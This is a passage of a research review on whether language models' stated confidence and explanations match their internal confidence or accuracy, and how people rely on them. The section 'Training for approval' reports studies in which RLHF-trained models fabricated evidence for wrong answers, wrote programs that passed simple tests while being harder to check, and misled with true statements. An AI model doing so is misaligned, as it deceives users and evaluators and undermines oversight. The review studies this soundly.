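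Liu and colleagues tested 16 models on ten datasets, covering subjects from general knowledge to mathematics. Average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 when the prompt did not ask the models to express uncertainty, and from 0.50 to 0.62 with whichever of five prompts worked best on each dataset. Larger models did only slightly better than smaller ones from the same family. In 2026, Yona and colleagues gave 0.5 to 0.7 as the typical range and concluded that models' words are only weakly aligned with their confidence. Much of the published evidence comes from models such as GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, so the range may not hold for today's strongest models.

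### Reasoning models

A reasoning model may write hundreds of sentences before answering, and readers can take the tone of those sentences as a sign of how sure the model is. Gani and colleagues measured whether that tone matches the model's confidence at each step. They tested seven models: DeepSeek-R1, a small model trained on its output, QwQ-32B, and two pairs of smaller models with and without reasoning training. The five datasets covered olympiad mathematics, graduate-level science, expert questions in many fields, legal reasoning, and stories that require several steps of inference.

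Different runs rarely contain the same steps, so it isn't enough to sample whole responses and compare them. The researchers used three estimates of confidence instead:

- **RCC** combines the probabilities of the tokens in a step, using hidden states to find links with the previous step. It then blends the result with a running value from earlier steps, in proportions of 40% to 60%.
- **DeepConf** measures how far the most probable token at each position stands out from the next few.
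- **Resampling** restarts the model just before a step, generates ten continuations, and takes the share that are consistent with the original step.

The three confidence measures can give different values for the same text. For example, QwQ-32B had to decide whether a sentence about powers of attorney overruled an earlier legal holding. Its reasoning was full of doubt, with an average decisiveness of 0.57, but it correctly answered no. Its confidence was 0.73 when measured by RCC, 0.68 by DeepConf and 0.88 by resampling, so the faithfulness of the same text was 0.75, 0.87 or 0.62, respectively.

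Some of this disagreement comes from the scales. DeepConf is an average of negative log-probabilities, which the researchers divided by 8 and capped at 1, so it isn't a probability. They chose 8 after looking at the range of values in early tests. Dividing by 10 would have turned the 0.68 into about 0.54, and the wording would have roughly matched the model's confidence. The estimates also measure different things. Resampling shows whether the model would take the same next step given its reasoning so far, not whether it is sure of the answer. QwQ-32B once gave a wrong answer after only three steps, and resampling put its confidence at 1.

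Reasoning models' confidence often falls within a narrow range, which leaves some of the ten cMFG bins empty. Gani and colleagues therefore introduced a variant, cMFG*, that puts the same number of responses in each bin, weights each bin by the range of confidence it covers, and ignores confidence levels the model never reaches. Averaged over the five datasets, the small DeepSeek model scored 0.77 with RCC, 0.78 with DeepConf and 0.66 with resampling. QwQ-32B scored 0.73, 0.76 and 0.67.

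These figures can't be compared with the usual, lower scores of 0.5 to 0.7, because a model that always sounds certain no longer scores 0.5. If a model's confidence ranged from 0.6 to 1 and it always sounded certain, its cMFG* would be about 0.8.

Reasoning training seems to make models' wording less decisive without lowering their confidence. On the graduate-level science questions, the decisiveness of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.80 to 0.46 after such training, while its RCC confidence rose from 0.84 to 0.89 and its cMFG* fell from 0.82 to 0.53. Across the main tests, confidence exceeded decisiveness in 65% of cases when measured by RCC, 54% by DeepConf, and about half by resampling. The judge may exaggerate the effect, because one of its scored examples gives a pair of questions a decisiveness of 0.01, so reasoning with repeated self-questioning will be scored as very hesitant. Still, a "Wait"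 or "I'm not sure" in a chain of thought is poor evidence that the model was actually uncertain at that point.

### Changing the prompt

*MetaFaith* presents a method of the same name in which one language model writes instructions for another. The instructions describe the second model as keenly aware of its own uncertainty and offer it a range of hedging phrases. The method needs no training and aims to make the second model's wording match its own confidence.

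On PopQA, a set of questions about obscure people and works, this raised GPT-4o mini's cMFG from 0.57 with a simple request to hedge to 0.75. Gemini 2.0 Flash rose from 0.60 to about 0.73, and Llama 3.1 70B from 0.53 to about 0.73. Most of the improvement may come from the examples of hedging. When Liu and colleagues kept these but removed the talk of self-awareness, GPT-4o mini still reached 0.69. Across the four models in this experiment, the hedging examples alone accounted for between half and three quarters of the gain. None of the scores exceeded the 0.75 that a fixed hedge could achieve, so cMFG alone doesn't show that the models had learned to tell their firm answers from their guesses.

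Human raters preferred the new responses to those from the simple request 83% of the time. This is evidence only of plausibility, since raters can't see how confident a model was.

The same approach failed with reasoning models. Gani and colleagues tried the *MetaFaith* instructions together with another prompt that asked models to express their own confidence. The small DeepSeek model's accuracy on olympiad problems rose from 63% to 77%, but its cMFG* barely changed, from 0.79 to 0.78 with RCC. Averaged over models and datasets, the change in cMFG* was close to zero with all three estimators. An instruction can evidently change how a model reasons and how often it is right without making its wording match its confidence more closely.

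### Training a model on its own doubts

Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, fine-tuned models on their own answers, with hedges added to match how consistent those answers were. Their method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, works as follows:

1. Sample ten answers to each question from the model.
2. For each answer, estimate the model's confidence from how many of the other nine contradict it.
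3. Look up a phrase for that confidence, such as "likely" for 0.55 to 0.70 or "very likely" for 0.80 to 0.90, and work it into the answer.
4. Train the model on the hedged answers.

An answer about the town would become "It is likely that the town grew." The training doesn't require knowing whether the town grew, because it depends only on what the model tends to say.

Three models with 7 to 13 billion parameters scored 0.52 or 0.53 on PopQA before training and 0.71 to 0.79 after it. The largest did almost as well on two other sets of questions, scoring 0.76 and 0.77, and its accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points. Its mix of answers hardly changed. If it had, the model would be expressing confidence in different answers from those it gave before training. Its hedges also varied from question to question, which is better evidence than the score alone that it hadn't adopted a fixed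 hedge. For example, it called Woody Allen "very likely" to be the director of one film and its own suggestion for another "unlikely".

The choice of phrases causes a problem at the bottom of the scale, where any confidence up to 0.1 becomes "impossible". On PopQA, 34% of the largest model's answers used "impossible" and another 20% used "almost impossible". If a model's samples name 15 different directors for a film, it may have only a 7% chance of naming any one of them. "It is impossible that Smith directed it" suggests that Smith has been ruled out. "I don't know, but one guess is Smith" would describe the model's state much better, but the measure doesn't distinguish the two sentences if both sound like a low probability.

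Yona and colleagues raise two more concerns about this kind of training. The right hedge depends on what the model currently knows, so examples can go out of date as training continues. If an example attaches "I'm not sure" to a fact the model has since learned, it teaches the model to express doubt it doesn't have. The model might also learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a question mentions somebody obscure, without drawing on its own confidence. Good scores on new questions don't rule this out, because models usually are less sure about obscure people. Checking whether the model still hedges obscure facts it gets right on every run could help detect the shortcut.

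A single degree of confidence also isn't enough to choose the best wording. When asked who produced "Right Now", GPT-4 replied that it wasn't certain which song or project of that name the user meant. The user can resolve that doubt by saying which one they meant. If GPT-4 had replied "I don't remember who produced it", someone would need to look up the answer, even if both replies sounded equally unsure.

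### Training a model to state how often it is right

Other methods train a model's stated confidence to match its accuracy. Ordinary reinforcement learning on questions with known answers rewards a model for being right, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence q along with its answer, and changed the reward to

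> R = correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the *Brier score*, a standard penalty for inaccurate forecasts. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards.

Suppose an answer has a 67% chance of being right. If the model states 100% confidence, it scores 1 when right and −1 when wrong, an average of 0.34. If it states 67%, it scores 0.89 when right and −0.45 when wrong, an average of 0.45, which is the highest average any stated confidence can achieve for this answer. An answer with probability p of being right scores at most p² on average, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

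This second property depends on the choice of penalty. A logarithmic penalty also encourages accurate forecasts, but when the model has a 50% chance of being right, its best average reward is 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19. It could get a higher reward of 0 by giving an answer that was certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence.

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions whose supporting passages were sometimes missing. With the ordinary reward, the model's stated confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 37 percentage points and was no higher for right answers than for wrong ones. With RLCR, the average difference was 3 points, and accuracy was about the same (62% against 63%). On mathematics, the difference fell from 26 points to 10. On unfamiliar kinds of question, it fell from 46 points but was still 21.

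| Method | What the model's stated confidence should match | Does training need correct answers? |
|---|---|---|
| *MetaFaith* | The model's own confidence | No training |
| Faithful Uncertainty Tuning | The model's own confidence | No |
| RLCR | How often the model is right | Yes |

### Choosing between the two targets

The two targets differ when a model is consistently mistaken. If all 20 sampled answers say that the town grew, "The town certainly grew" is faithful even if the town shrank. Eikema and colleagues acknowledge that such faithfully worded answers can mislead users. Yona and colleagues call these errors "honest mistakes" and argue that only better knowledge will remove them. If answers like this are right 60% of the time, a statement of 60% confidence from a model trained to match its accuracy would be more useful to a reader who wants to know about the town.

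But the same statement would describe the model poorly. Yona and colleagues imagine a model that has learned a false claim from conspiracy forums and repeats it on every run. Training it to say "I think so, but I'm really not sure" would improve its calibration but hide how strongly it favours the claim. They also argue that a model that can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones could be calibrated only by hedging every answer equally. Training can sometimes do better than that. After RLCR, the model's stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones moderately well, with an AUROC of 0.69.

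Liu and colleagues report that methods meant to improve calibration can severely reduce faithfulness. One method, which asks a model to list relevant facts and reflect on them first, lowered GPT-4o mini's cMFG on PopQA from 0.57 to 0.21, and another lowered it to 0.13. These drops may be partly an artifact of the metric. For answers with one assertion, even the worst possible wording would score 0.25 if all ten bins contained answers, so the lower scores suggest that some bins were empty. Across datasets, Liu and colleagues also found mostly weak correlations between how faithful a model's wording was and how well its confidence matched its accuracy, so success on one is a poor predictor of success on the other.

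An explanation of a prediction needs to state the model's own confidence, and a justification needs to state its accuracy. A writer who has both figures can give both if the wording makes clear which is which, as in "The model answered 'true' in 19 of 20 runs, but its answers to questions like this are right only about 60% of the time."

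## What readers conclude from explanations and justifications

Wording that matches a model's confidence is useful only if readers draw the right conclusions from it. Researchers test this by showing people a model's answer, usually with some supporting text. Some then ask people how likely the answer is to be right, and others measure *reliance*, which is how often people adopt the answer. More reliance is good when the model is right and bad when it is wrong.

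Researchers usually call the supporting texts explanations, but most are justifications. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) state in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* that their explanations describe why an answer is correct, and not necessarily why the model gave it.

### Beliefs about the model

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked 301 people to estimate the probability that answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o were right. Each person saw 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, but not the model's own probabilities.

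Of these people, 122 saw the explanations the models wrote by default. They tended to overestimate how often the models were right, and they could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Their estimates had an AUROC of about 0.6, where guessing gives 0.5, while the models' own probabilities reached 0.75 to 0.78. People who thought they knew a subject well did no better than the rest.

Some of the overestimation may come from the choice of questions. The researchers spread them fairly evenly across the models' confidence levels, so the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. Anyone used to a more accurate model would probably have guessed too high. The choice of questions doesn't explain why people had trouble telling right answers from wrong ones.

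The other 179 people saw explanations that the models had been instructed to write at one of three levels of confidence ("not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure") and one of three lengths. The shortest version was a single sentence such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]", and the longest was typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model. Readers were more confident when the wording was more confident. They were also more confident when the explanation was longer, although the extra text didn't help them spot wrong answers. Their AUROC was 0.54 with the long versions and 0.57 with the single sentence.

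To estimate the effect of matching wording to confidence, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the judgements for which the wording happened to fit the model's confidence. In this subset, readers' estimates were closer to the truth and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones than with the default explanations. But this is only a simulation, since nobody in the experiment used a model with well-matched wording. People who used such a model might learn over time that its hedges reflected its confidence and pay more attention to them.

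The experiment also provides little evidence about the reasons for doubt, because the models produced doubts on request. When GPT-3.5 was told to sound unsure about a question in which two carts collide and stick together, it wrote that the carts might not be moving in the same direction, which is impossible. So the improvement came from stating the right amount of doubt, whether or not the reasons for it were real.

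### Agreement with right and wrong answers

Kim and colleagues gave 308 people eight questions, each with two possible answers and a reply from a fictional AI system called Theta. Half the replies were wrong. The researchers got the explanations by asking ChatGPT why the right answer was correct, and then why the wrong answer was correct, so each explanation justified an answer chosen in advance. Some replies also had links to sources.

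| Shown with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

Agreement with wrong answers was high even when Theta gave no support, because the researchers had picked questions that most people got wrong in a pilot. Averaged over replies with and without sources, explanations raised agreement with right answers by about 9 percentage points and with wrong answers by about 7. These effects nearly cancelled out, so people's own accuracy rose by only about one point, but they became more confident.

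Sources helped more, raising accuracy from about 46% to 52%, even though 189 of the 308 people never clicked on one. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked on a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had links but didn't use them.

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but listed Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million. People agreed with the wrong answer 70% of the time when its explanation contradicted itself and 83% when it didn't, compared with about 73% when there was no explanation. A visible contradiction therefore seems to cancel an explanation's persuasive effect, and may make people slightly less likely to agree than if they had seen no explanation.

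This evidence is weaker than the rest of the experiment's evidence. The researchers didn't plant the contradictions, and the three questions may have differed from the others in other ways. No explanation for a right answer contradicted itself, so it is unclear whether contradictions would discourage people just as much from accepting right answers.

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, varied how persuasively the explanations were written. They asked 320 people to predict either whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a table of facts about the person and GPT-4o's prediction. One group saw nothing else, and the others also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. Each participant judged 20 cases and found out after each one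 whether they had been right.

Accuracy was about the same in every group, and so was the match between people's confidence and their accuracy. Reliance rose most clearly with the neutral explanations, although the researchers had expected more persuasive texts to increase reliance and lower accuracy. The extremely persuasive explanations had less effect, perhaps because participants didn't find them convincing. Some of these explanations used exaggerated or manipulative language, which may have made people wary.

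An unplanned analysis by Marusich and colleagues helps explain why relying more on a fairly accurate model didn't make people more accurate. With explanations, people followed the model more often both when it was right and when it was wrong, and the increase was at least as large when it was wrong. People also took longer to decide after reading the extremely persuasive texts, though decision times varied widely. About 30% of participants were more accurate than the model when given the prediction alone or a neutral explanation, compared with 23% for the two persuasive versions combined, but this difference could be due to chance.

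None of this shows what would happen if readers also saw the case against an answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested that with about 25 people per group, all of whom had finished high school. They judged answers to hard mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, knowing enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Half the answers were wrong. The rates for wrong answers below follow from the accuracy figures in the paper:

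| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Case for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Case for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |
| The model's full chain of thought | 76% | 55% | 60% |

The one-sided case made people more willing to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong. When they saw both sides, they accepted fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones. This fits the calculations about filtered evidence, in which a reader who sees only one side ends up too confident. However, each figure for right or wrong answers comes from fewer than 100 judgements, so the gap between 58% and 47% could easily be due to chance.

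The two-sided text wasn't a faithful explanation either, because a second model wrote it after the first had answered. If the benefit is real, it came from reading the opposing argument rather than from learning what determined the first model's answer.

### Training for approval

Developers commonly train language models on human preferences, which could make the models' justifications more persuasive. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a second model called a *reward model* learns to imitate their ratings, and the first model learns to produce outputs that score well. If people rate wrong answers highly when they come with persuasive arguments, the training rewards the model for producing such arguments.

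Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reported that this happens. They trained some small models to answer questions about a long story and argue for their answers, and others to write programs. Thirty-five people then had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program.

After the models were trained, people approved of their outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the models were hardly more accurate. The share of wrong answers about the stories that people accepted rose from 41% to 65% with one reward model and from 47% to 70% with another. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose from 30% to 48%. The trained models selected or invented evidence for wrong answers, and wrote programs that passed simple tests but were harder to read.

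Later work casts doubt on how far this applies to ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report from their review of the code that the training set-up cut the stories so short that about 87% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. This left the model little chance of finding the right answer. The reward model didn't see the story at all, so it had no way to recognise a right answer.

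Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the three training set-ups with full stories, a newer model and reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it didn't fall as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the experiment with human judges.

*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique, includes a reply in which the original researchers defend the set-up as realistic. They argue that training software often cuts long texts and that real evaluators don't have time to check a long document either. That is a reasonable defence of studying the case. But when whoever gives the reward can't check the answer, a model can earn more approval only by being more convincing. The experiment doesn't show that training has this effect when the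 evaluator can check.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) examines which misleading techniques do the most harm after such training, based on the choices people made after using an AI assistant in a marketplace scenario. Weasel words became less harmful, while *paltering*, which means misleading someone with true statements, became more harmful. The one-sided case for the town's growth is an example of paltering.

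### When explanations help people to catch mistakes

Explanations don't always increase agreement indiscriminately in experiments. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports opposite results for two kinds of task.

The first was a set of visual puzzles in which people work out the missing panel in a pattern. In one experiment, 27 people answered each puzzle three times, first unaided, then after seeing an AI system's answer, and then after also seeing its explanation. Their accuracy was 37% unaided, 50% with the answer, and 49% with the explanation. Their confidence barely changed when they saw the answer, but rose when they saw the explanation. In a second experiment with 100 people, those who read an explanation from a language model corrected 16% of its mistakes, while those who saw a probability for each option corrected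 38%. The differences between the groups fell just short of statistical significance.

The other task used logic questions from the American law school admission test, with 20 people in each group. The AI system answered 60% of them correctly.

| Shown with the answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Corrected its mistakes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 63% | 28% | 49% |
| Probabilities | 55% | 35% | 47% |
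| Explanation by an expert | 68% | 36% | 56% |
| Explanation by a language model | 89% | 48% | 73% |

Here the model's explanations helped people both to accept right answers and to reject wrong ones, probably because people could check the explanations. A logic question contains everything needed to answer it, so a careful reader can compare the explanation's argument with the question. Theta's users couldn't make such a check without following a link, and most of the people who judged the entrance exam problems didn't know enough to find a mistake. The contradiction about Brazil's population was unusual in that anyone could see it with a little arithmetic.

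The two experiments used different models as well as different tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet explained the puzzles, while ChatGPT-5 explained the logic questions, and a newer model may write better explanations. Even with the best support, people missed more than half of the mistakes.

### Explaining the doubt instead of the verdict

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) compared explanations of a model's uncertainty with explanations of its verdict. Their 208 participants each assessed eight claims from fact-checking websites. For each claim, they saw a language model's verdict, a figure for its certainty and two pieces of evidence they could click to open. One group also read an explanation of the uncertainty, produced with the fact-checking method CLUE, another read an explanation of the verdict, and the third read a sentence that only restated the verdict and the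 certainty. Participants then chose whether to use the model's prediction or do more research.

| | Uncertainty explanation | Verdict explanation | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the prediction when it was right | 71% | 76% | 73% |
| Used the prediction when it was wrong | 32% | 39% | 36% |
| Said they relied on the evidence | 65% | 71% | 68% |
| Said they relied on the explanation | 59% | 61% | 34% |
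| Said they relied on the certainty figure | 27% | 31% | 35% |
| Opened all the evidence | 55% | 57% | 83% |

The type of explanation made no significant difference to reliance, confidence or trust. People used the evidence most, and all but three of the 208 opened at least some of it. In their comments, several described comparing the explanation with the evidence and losing trust when the two didn't match.

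Unlike with Theta, explanations didn't increase reliance on wrong predictions here, probably because the evidence was one click away on the same page and most people read it. But the explanations did make people check less. Without an explanation, people opened both documents 83% of the time, compared with a little over half the time with one.

The result is evidence against a large effect, at least for readers who already have the evidence and a certainty figure, but a smaller effect is possible. Overall, people used the prediction 52% of the time with uncertainty explanations and 58% of the time with verdict explanations. The reported statistics imply a margin of error of about 6 points on that difference, so the true reduction could be anything from zero to about 12 points. Because every group saw the certainty figure, the experiment didn't test the more worrying case, in which people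 read a confident justification with no sign of doubt.

The uncertainty explanations were also hard to follow. One claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. The model classified this as false, with 31% certainty. According to the explanation, the phrase "will 'never generate' the energy invested" agreed with the claim and so lowered the certainty. But the phrase came from a headline denying that a professor had said this. If the phrase did lower the model's certainty, the explanation was faithful and showed that the model had misread the headline. A reader could just as easily have thought the explanation was muddled, and one participant called some of the explanations "very contradictory and confused".

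The certainty figure may have confused people, because it was based on entropy and wasn't the probability of the verdict. For the town, for example, one minus the entropy is 8%, even though the model gives "true" a probability of 67%. In the experiment reported in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), 192 people answered medical questions with a language model's help. How finely the display broke down the uncertainty affected both how much they relied on the model and how they checked its answers.

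### Better beliefs and better decisions

In Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, matched wording gave readers better beliefs about the model but didn't help them answer the multiple-choice questions. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Learning that the model is uncertain about a question doesn't help a reader answer it if they have no better answer.

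Other evidence on whether uncertainty information improves decisions is mixed. Palod and colleagues cite work by Zhang and others in which confidence scores improved people's trust in a model but not their decisions. Marusich and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment of their own in which information about a classifier's uncertainty led to better decisions than its prediction alone.

The visual puzzle results suggest that people may not use all of this information. Participants who saw the model's probabilities got 60.5% of the puzzles right. Cohen and colleagues calculated that accuracy would have risen to 69.5% under a simple rule: use the model's answer when its top option is much more probable than the next, and the person's answer otherwise. However, they worked out the rule afterwards, using the same responses.

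Knowing how unsure a model is becomes more clearly useful when people can do more than accept or replace its answer. Suppose acting on a wrong verdict about the town would cost a reader £100, and she could check the verdict by ordering the official figures for £20. If the one-sided case has left her 92% sure that the town grew, she expects to lose only £8 by not checking, so she doesn't order them. If a better explanation conveys the model's 67% confidence and she adopts it, she expects to lose £33, so she should check. Her best guess is "true" either way, so a test that scored only her guess would show no benefit from the better explanation. This example assumes that the model's 67% matches how often it is right.

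Warren and colleagues did offer people this kind of choice by letting them ask for more research. People used 63% of the predictions with high certainty and 47% of those with low certainty. Using the high-certainty predictions more often would normally be sensible, but the researchers had balanced the eight claims so that the model was wrong equally often at both levels of certainty. That let them separate the effects of certainty and correctness, but it also meant that nobody could make better decisions by considering the model's certainty.

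## When a justification is what people need

A reader who can check an answer herself has little need to know how the model found it. Suppose an AI system reports that 8,051 isn't a prime number because it equals 83 × 97. One multiplication confirms this, whether the system searched for the factors, remembered them or guessed. A quotation from a trusted source can also be enough, such as an encyclopedia sentence that gives Ulm as Einstein's birthplace.

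### Answers that readers can check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that supporting text improves people's decisions only to the extent that it helps them verify the answer. Fok and Weld think the text's faithfulness matters much less for a single decision. In one of their examples, an AI system says that a maze has a way out and draws the path. Anyone can check the path by following it with a finger, which is much quicker than solving the maze.

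Being able to check a system's answers can make even a poor system useful. Fok and Weld imagine an image classifier that is right only 10% of the time, but whose supporting text always shows whether it is right. A person who is right 50% of the time on her own would accept the correct 10% and answer the rest herself, raising her accuracy to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5, or 55%.

They also compared 29 experimental results. In all five cases where they judged that the explanation let people check the AI's answer, people and AI together did better than either alone. In the other 24, they did better in only three, and in those the AI's answers and confidence scores gave the same benefit without any explanation. However, Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed checking, presumably knowing how the experiments had turned out. For example, they classed explanations of logical reasoning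 questions as uncheckable, but in a later experiment Cohen and colleagues found that a language model's explanations of such questions helped people a good deal.

Sometimes people can verify one answer to a question but not the opposite answer. A valid path proves that the maze has a way out, but a blocked path doesn't prove that it has none. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, a path to one of them isn't enough to answer it. Fok and Weld expect that people would need to see the shortest path to each exit, so a justification sometimes has to show the alternatives too.

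Most uncertain predictions have nothing like the path through the maze. Whether a defendant will reoffend depends partly on events that haven't happened yet. In the town example, a reader can confirm from the school's figures that enrolment rose, but that verifies only one of the premises. A census would show whether the town grew, but a reader who had one wouldn't need the model.

When a person cannot check a model's prediction, Fok and Weld suggest judging her reliance on the model by what she could have expected beforehand. If two loan applicants look identical and receive the same prediction, but the first repays and the second defaults, it would be odd to call the lender's trust in the model appropriate in only the first case. Likewise, a reader who could only guess about the town does well to accept a calibrated 67%, even if the town later turns out to have shrunk. To do this, she needs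 to know the model's confidence and past accuracy, and a list of favourable facts gives her neither.

More accurate models don't necessarily write justifications that are easier to check. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) measured how well raters could tell right answers from wrong ones after reading a model's justification. They divided the right and wrong answers by whether a rater had judged them correctly from the answer alone, then gave the four groups equal weight. A rater who accepts every answer scores 0.5 on this measure.

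Across seven models and five sets of questions, the most accurate models tended to have some of the lowest scores. Training one small model on preferences made its errors harder to spot. Some of its wrong answers to school maths problems looked right without a justification, and the share of these that raters caught fell from 72% to 60%. The raters were language models, whose judgements agreed moderately well with those of 19 students.

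Raters benefited from new information, such as a comparison with the model's other attempts at a maths problem or an outside fact-check of a factual answer, but not from a change of style or from wording matched to the model's confidence. Retrieved passages also provide new information. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) reports that both retrieved passages and model-written explanations helped people assess answers more efficiently and no less accurately. However, the explanations increased people's reliance on the AI and the passages reduced it, compared with having only the source document.

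### What a faithful explanation can't justify

Scientists often train a model that predicts well, find out which features it uses, and conclude that they have learned how the phenomenon works. Oh and Jin argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that this conclusion doesn't follow, even from a perfectly reliable model and a perfectly faithful explanation. They represent the steps as

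> f ← h* ← g*

where f is the real process, h* is a model that approximates it, and g* is an explanation that approximates the model. Testing reliability means comparing the model's predictions with real outcomes, and testing faithfulness means comparing the explanation with the model. Neither comparison involves the inner workings of the real process.

They argue from three cases. In the easiest, researchers trained networks to detect a viral infection from chest X-rays. The networks relied partly on the markers that show which side of the body is which. Swapping these markers between positive and negative images changed the output far more than swapping random patches, so it was accurate to say the markers mattered to the networks. But the markers were informative only because the positive and negative images came from different sources. At new hospitals, the networks lost about half their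 performance.

Further testing exposed that mistake, but it might not expose others. Suppose patients' positioning correlates with illness at every hospital where anyone can test the model. A model that relies on positioning and one that relies on signs of disease would make the same predictions at all of them. To tell the two apart, someone would need to know enough about X-rays to think of positioning an ill patient like a healthy one, and would need to arrange it.

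The last case has no misleading features. Two models match the real process on every possible input, but only one works the way the process does. Both are perfectly reliable, and each could have a perfectly faithful explanation. A scientist with only one of them can't tell from its reliability and its explanation whether it works the way the process does.

One reply is to build causal assumptions into the model so that it has to work as the real process does. Oh and Jin answer that any knowledge of the process then comes from the assumptions. The assumptions also specify only the main steps, so the model may still carry out each step differently from the real process.

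This shows that reliability and faithfulness can't establish how the world works, but they could still be evidence about it. If models are more likely to rely on a feature when it plays a real part in the process, learning that a model relies on it should make it somewhat more likely that the feature plays such a part. How much more likely depends on how often models in that field pick up accidental cues, which is the sort of outside knowledge Oh and Jin say scientists have to supply. They accept that a faithful explanation, combined with such knowledge, can suggest hypotheses worth testing.

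The model's track record may be enough for a reader who asks only whether the town grew. But a planner who wants to know what makes towns grow can't learn that from the fact that enrolment affected the model's prediction most.

### The case against after-the-fact explanations

In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) argue that a justification is more useful to people affected by automated decisions than the explanations current methods can give them. They use "justification" to mean moral reasons that make a decision acceptable, rather than evidence that a prediction is correct.

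They mainly criticise SHAP and a similar tool called LIME, which both use a simpler model to explain a complex one. Suppose the complex model refuses Steve a loan. LIME fits a linear formula to the model's behaviour around Steve's case and reports what the formula implies, perhaps that he would have got the loan with a higher income. It would fit a different formula for another applicant, Stacey, because a straight line that fits a curve near one point won't fit it everywhere. Babic and his co-authors conclude that such formulas rationalise single decisions and don't show how the model works.

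Babic illustrated the point at a 2022 conference, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Explanation and justification in partial view AI models*. He imagined a judge who denies a prisoner parole and a court clerk who attributes the decision to the prisoner's orange shirt. The clerk's account fits the data but explains very little.

The paper's argument rests on a distinction between *motivating* reasons, which move someone to act, and *normative* reasons, which count in favour of the act. LIME and SHAP are meant to provide motivating reasons but, in the authors' view, fail to do so. They don't provide good normative reasons either, because fitting a formula to a model doesn't track moral considerations. The authors prefer the example of an appeals court, which reviews the reasons a trial judge gave without trying to discover what really moved her. They add that people trust paracetamol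 because of clinical trials and regulators, even without a full account of how it works. Conversely, a perfectly transparent rule for allocating organs would lose people's trust if it penalised patients who drove red sports cars.

*Position: In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) defends the use of after-the-fact explanation methods in science. Human experts often make good decisions and then reconstruct their reasons inaccurately, and we accept their judgement because of their record. Oh argues that approximate explanations of models can also be useful if researchers state their limits and test them empirically. The defence excludes methods that do no better than assigning importance at random.

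An explanation of why Steve was refused has to be accurate about his case, so it is not a fault if the explanation for Stacey differs. Anyone with access to the model can test the claim about Steve's income by raising the income and running the model again. The criticism is therefore much stronger against untested approximations than against experiments on the model.

The appeals court comparison has a weakness too. Babic and his co-authors admit in a footnote that evidence of a bribe would matter on appeal, however good the judge's written reasons were. They also discuss Tom, whom an algorithm has placed low in the queue for a kidney, and suggest that we may want his race never to enter into the decision. Even if his medical condition would justify his place in the queue, the algorithm might also have used his race. We need an explanation to find out, so we can't check whether a system follows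 a moral rule about which reasons it may use without one.

### Reasons owed to people

Someone who has been refused a loan may want to know which facts the lender used, in case one is wrong, and whether those facts are an acceptable basis for refusing. The first request is for an explanation and the second for a justification, and she may be owed both. According to Babic and his co-authors, requiring a justification serves to give others something to scrutinise, make people stop and think, and show respect for the person affected.

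In the United States, Regulation B requires lenders who refuse credit to give the principal reasons. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, those reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the lender can't leave out a principal one. A lender whose system scored the age of the applicant's car must disclose that, even if the connection with creditworthiness is unclear. This is a duty to explain, because the lender must give the real reason even if it doesn't look like a good one.

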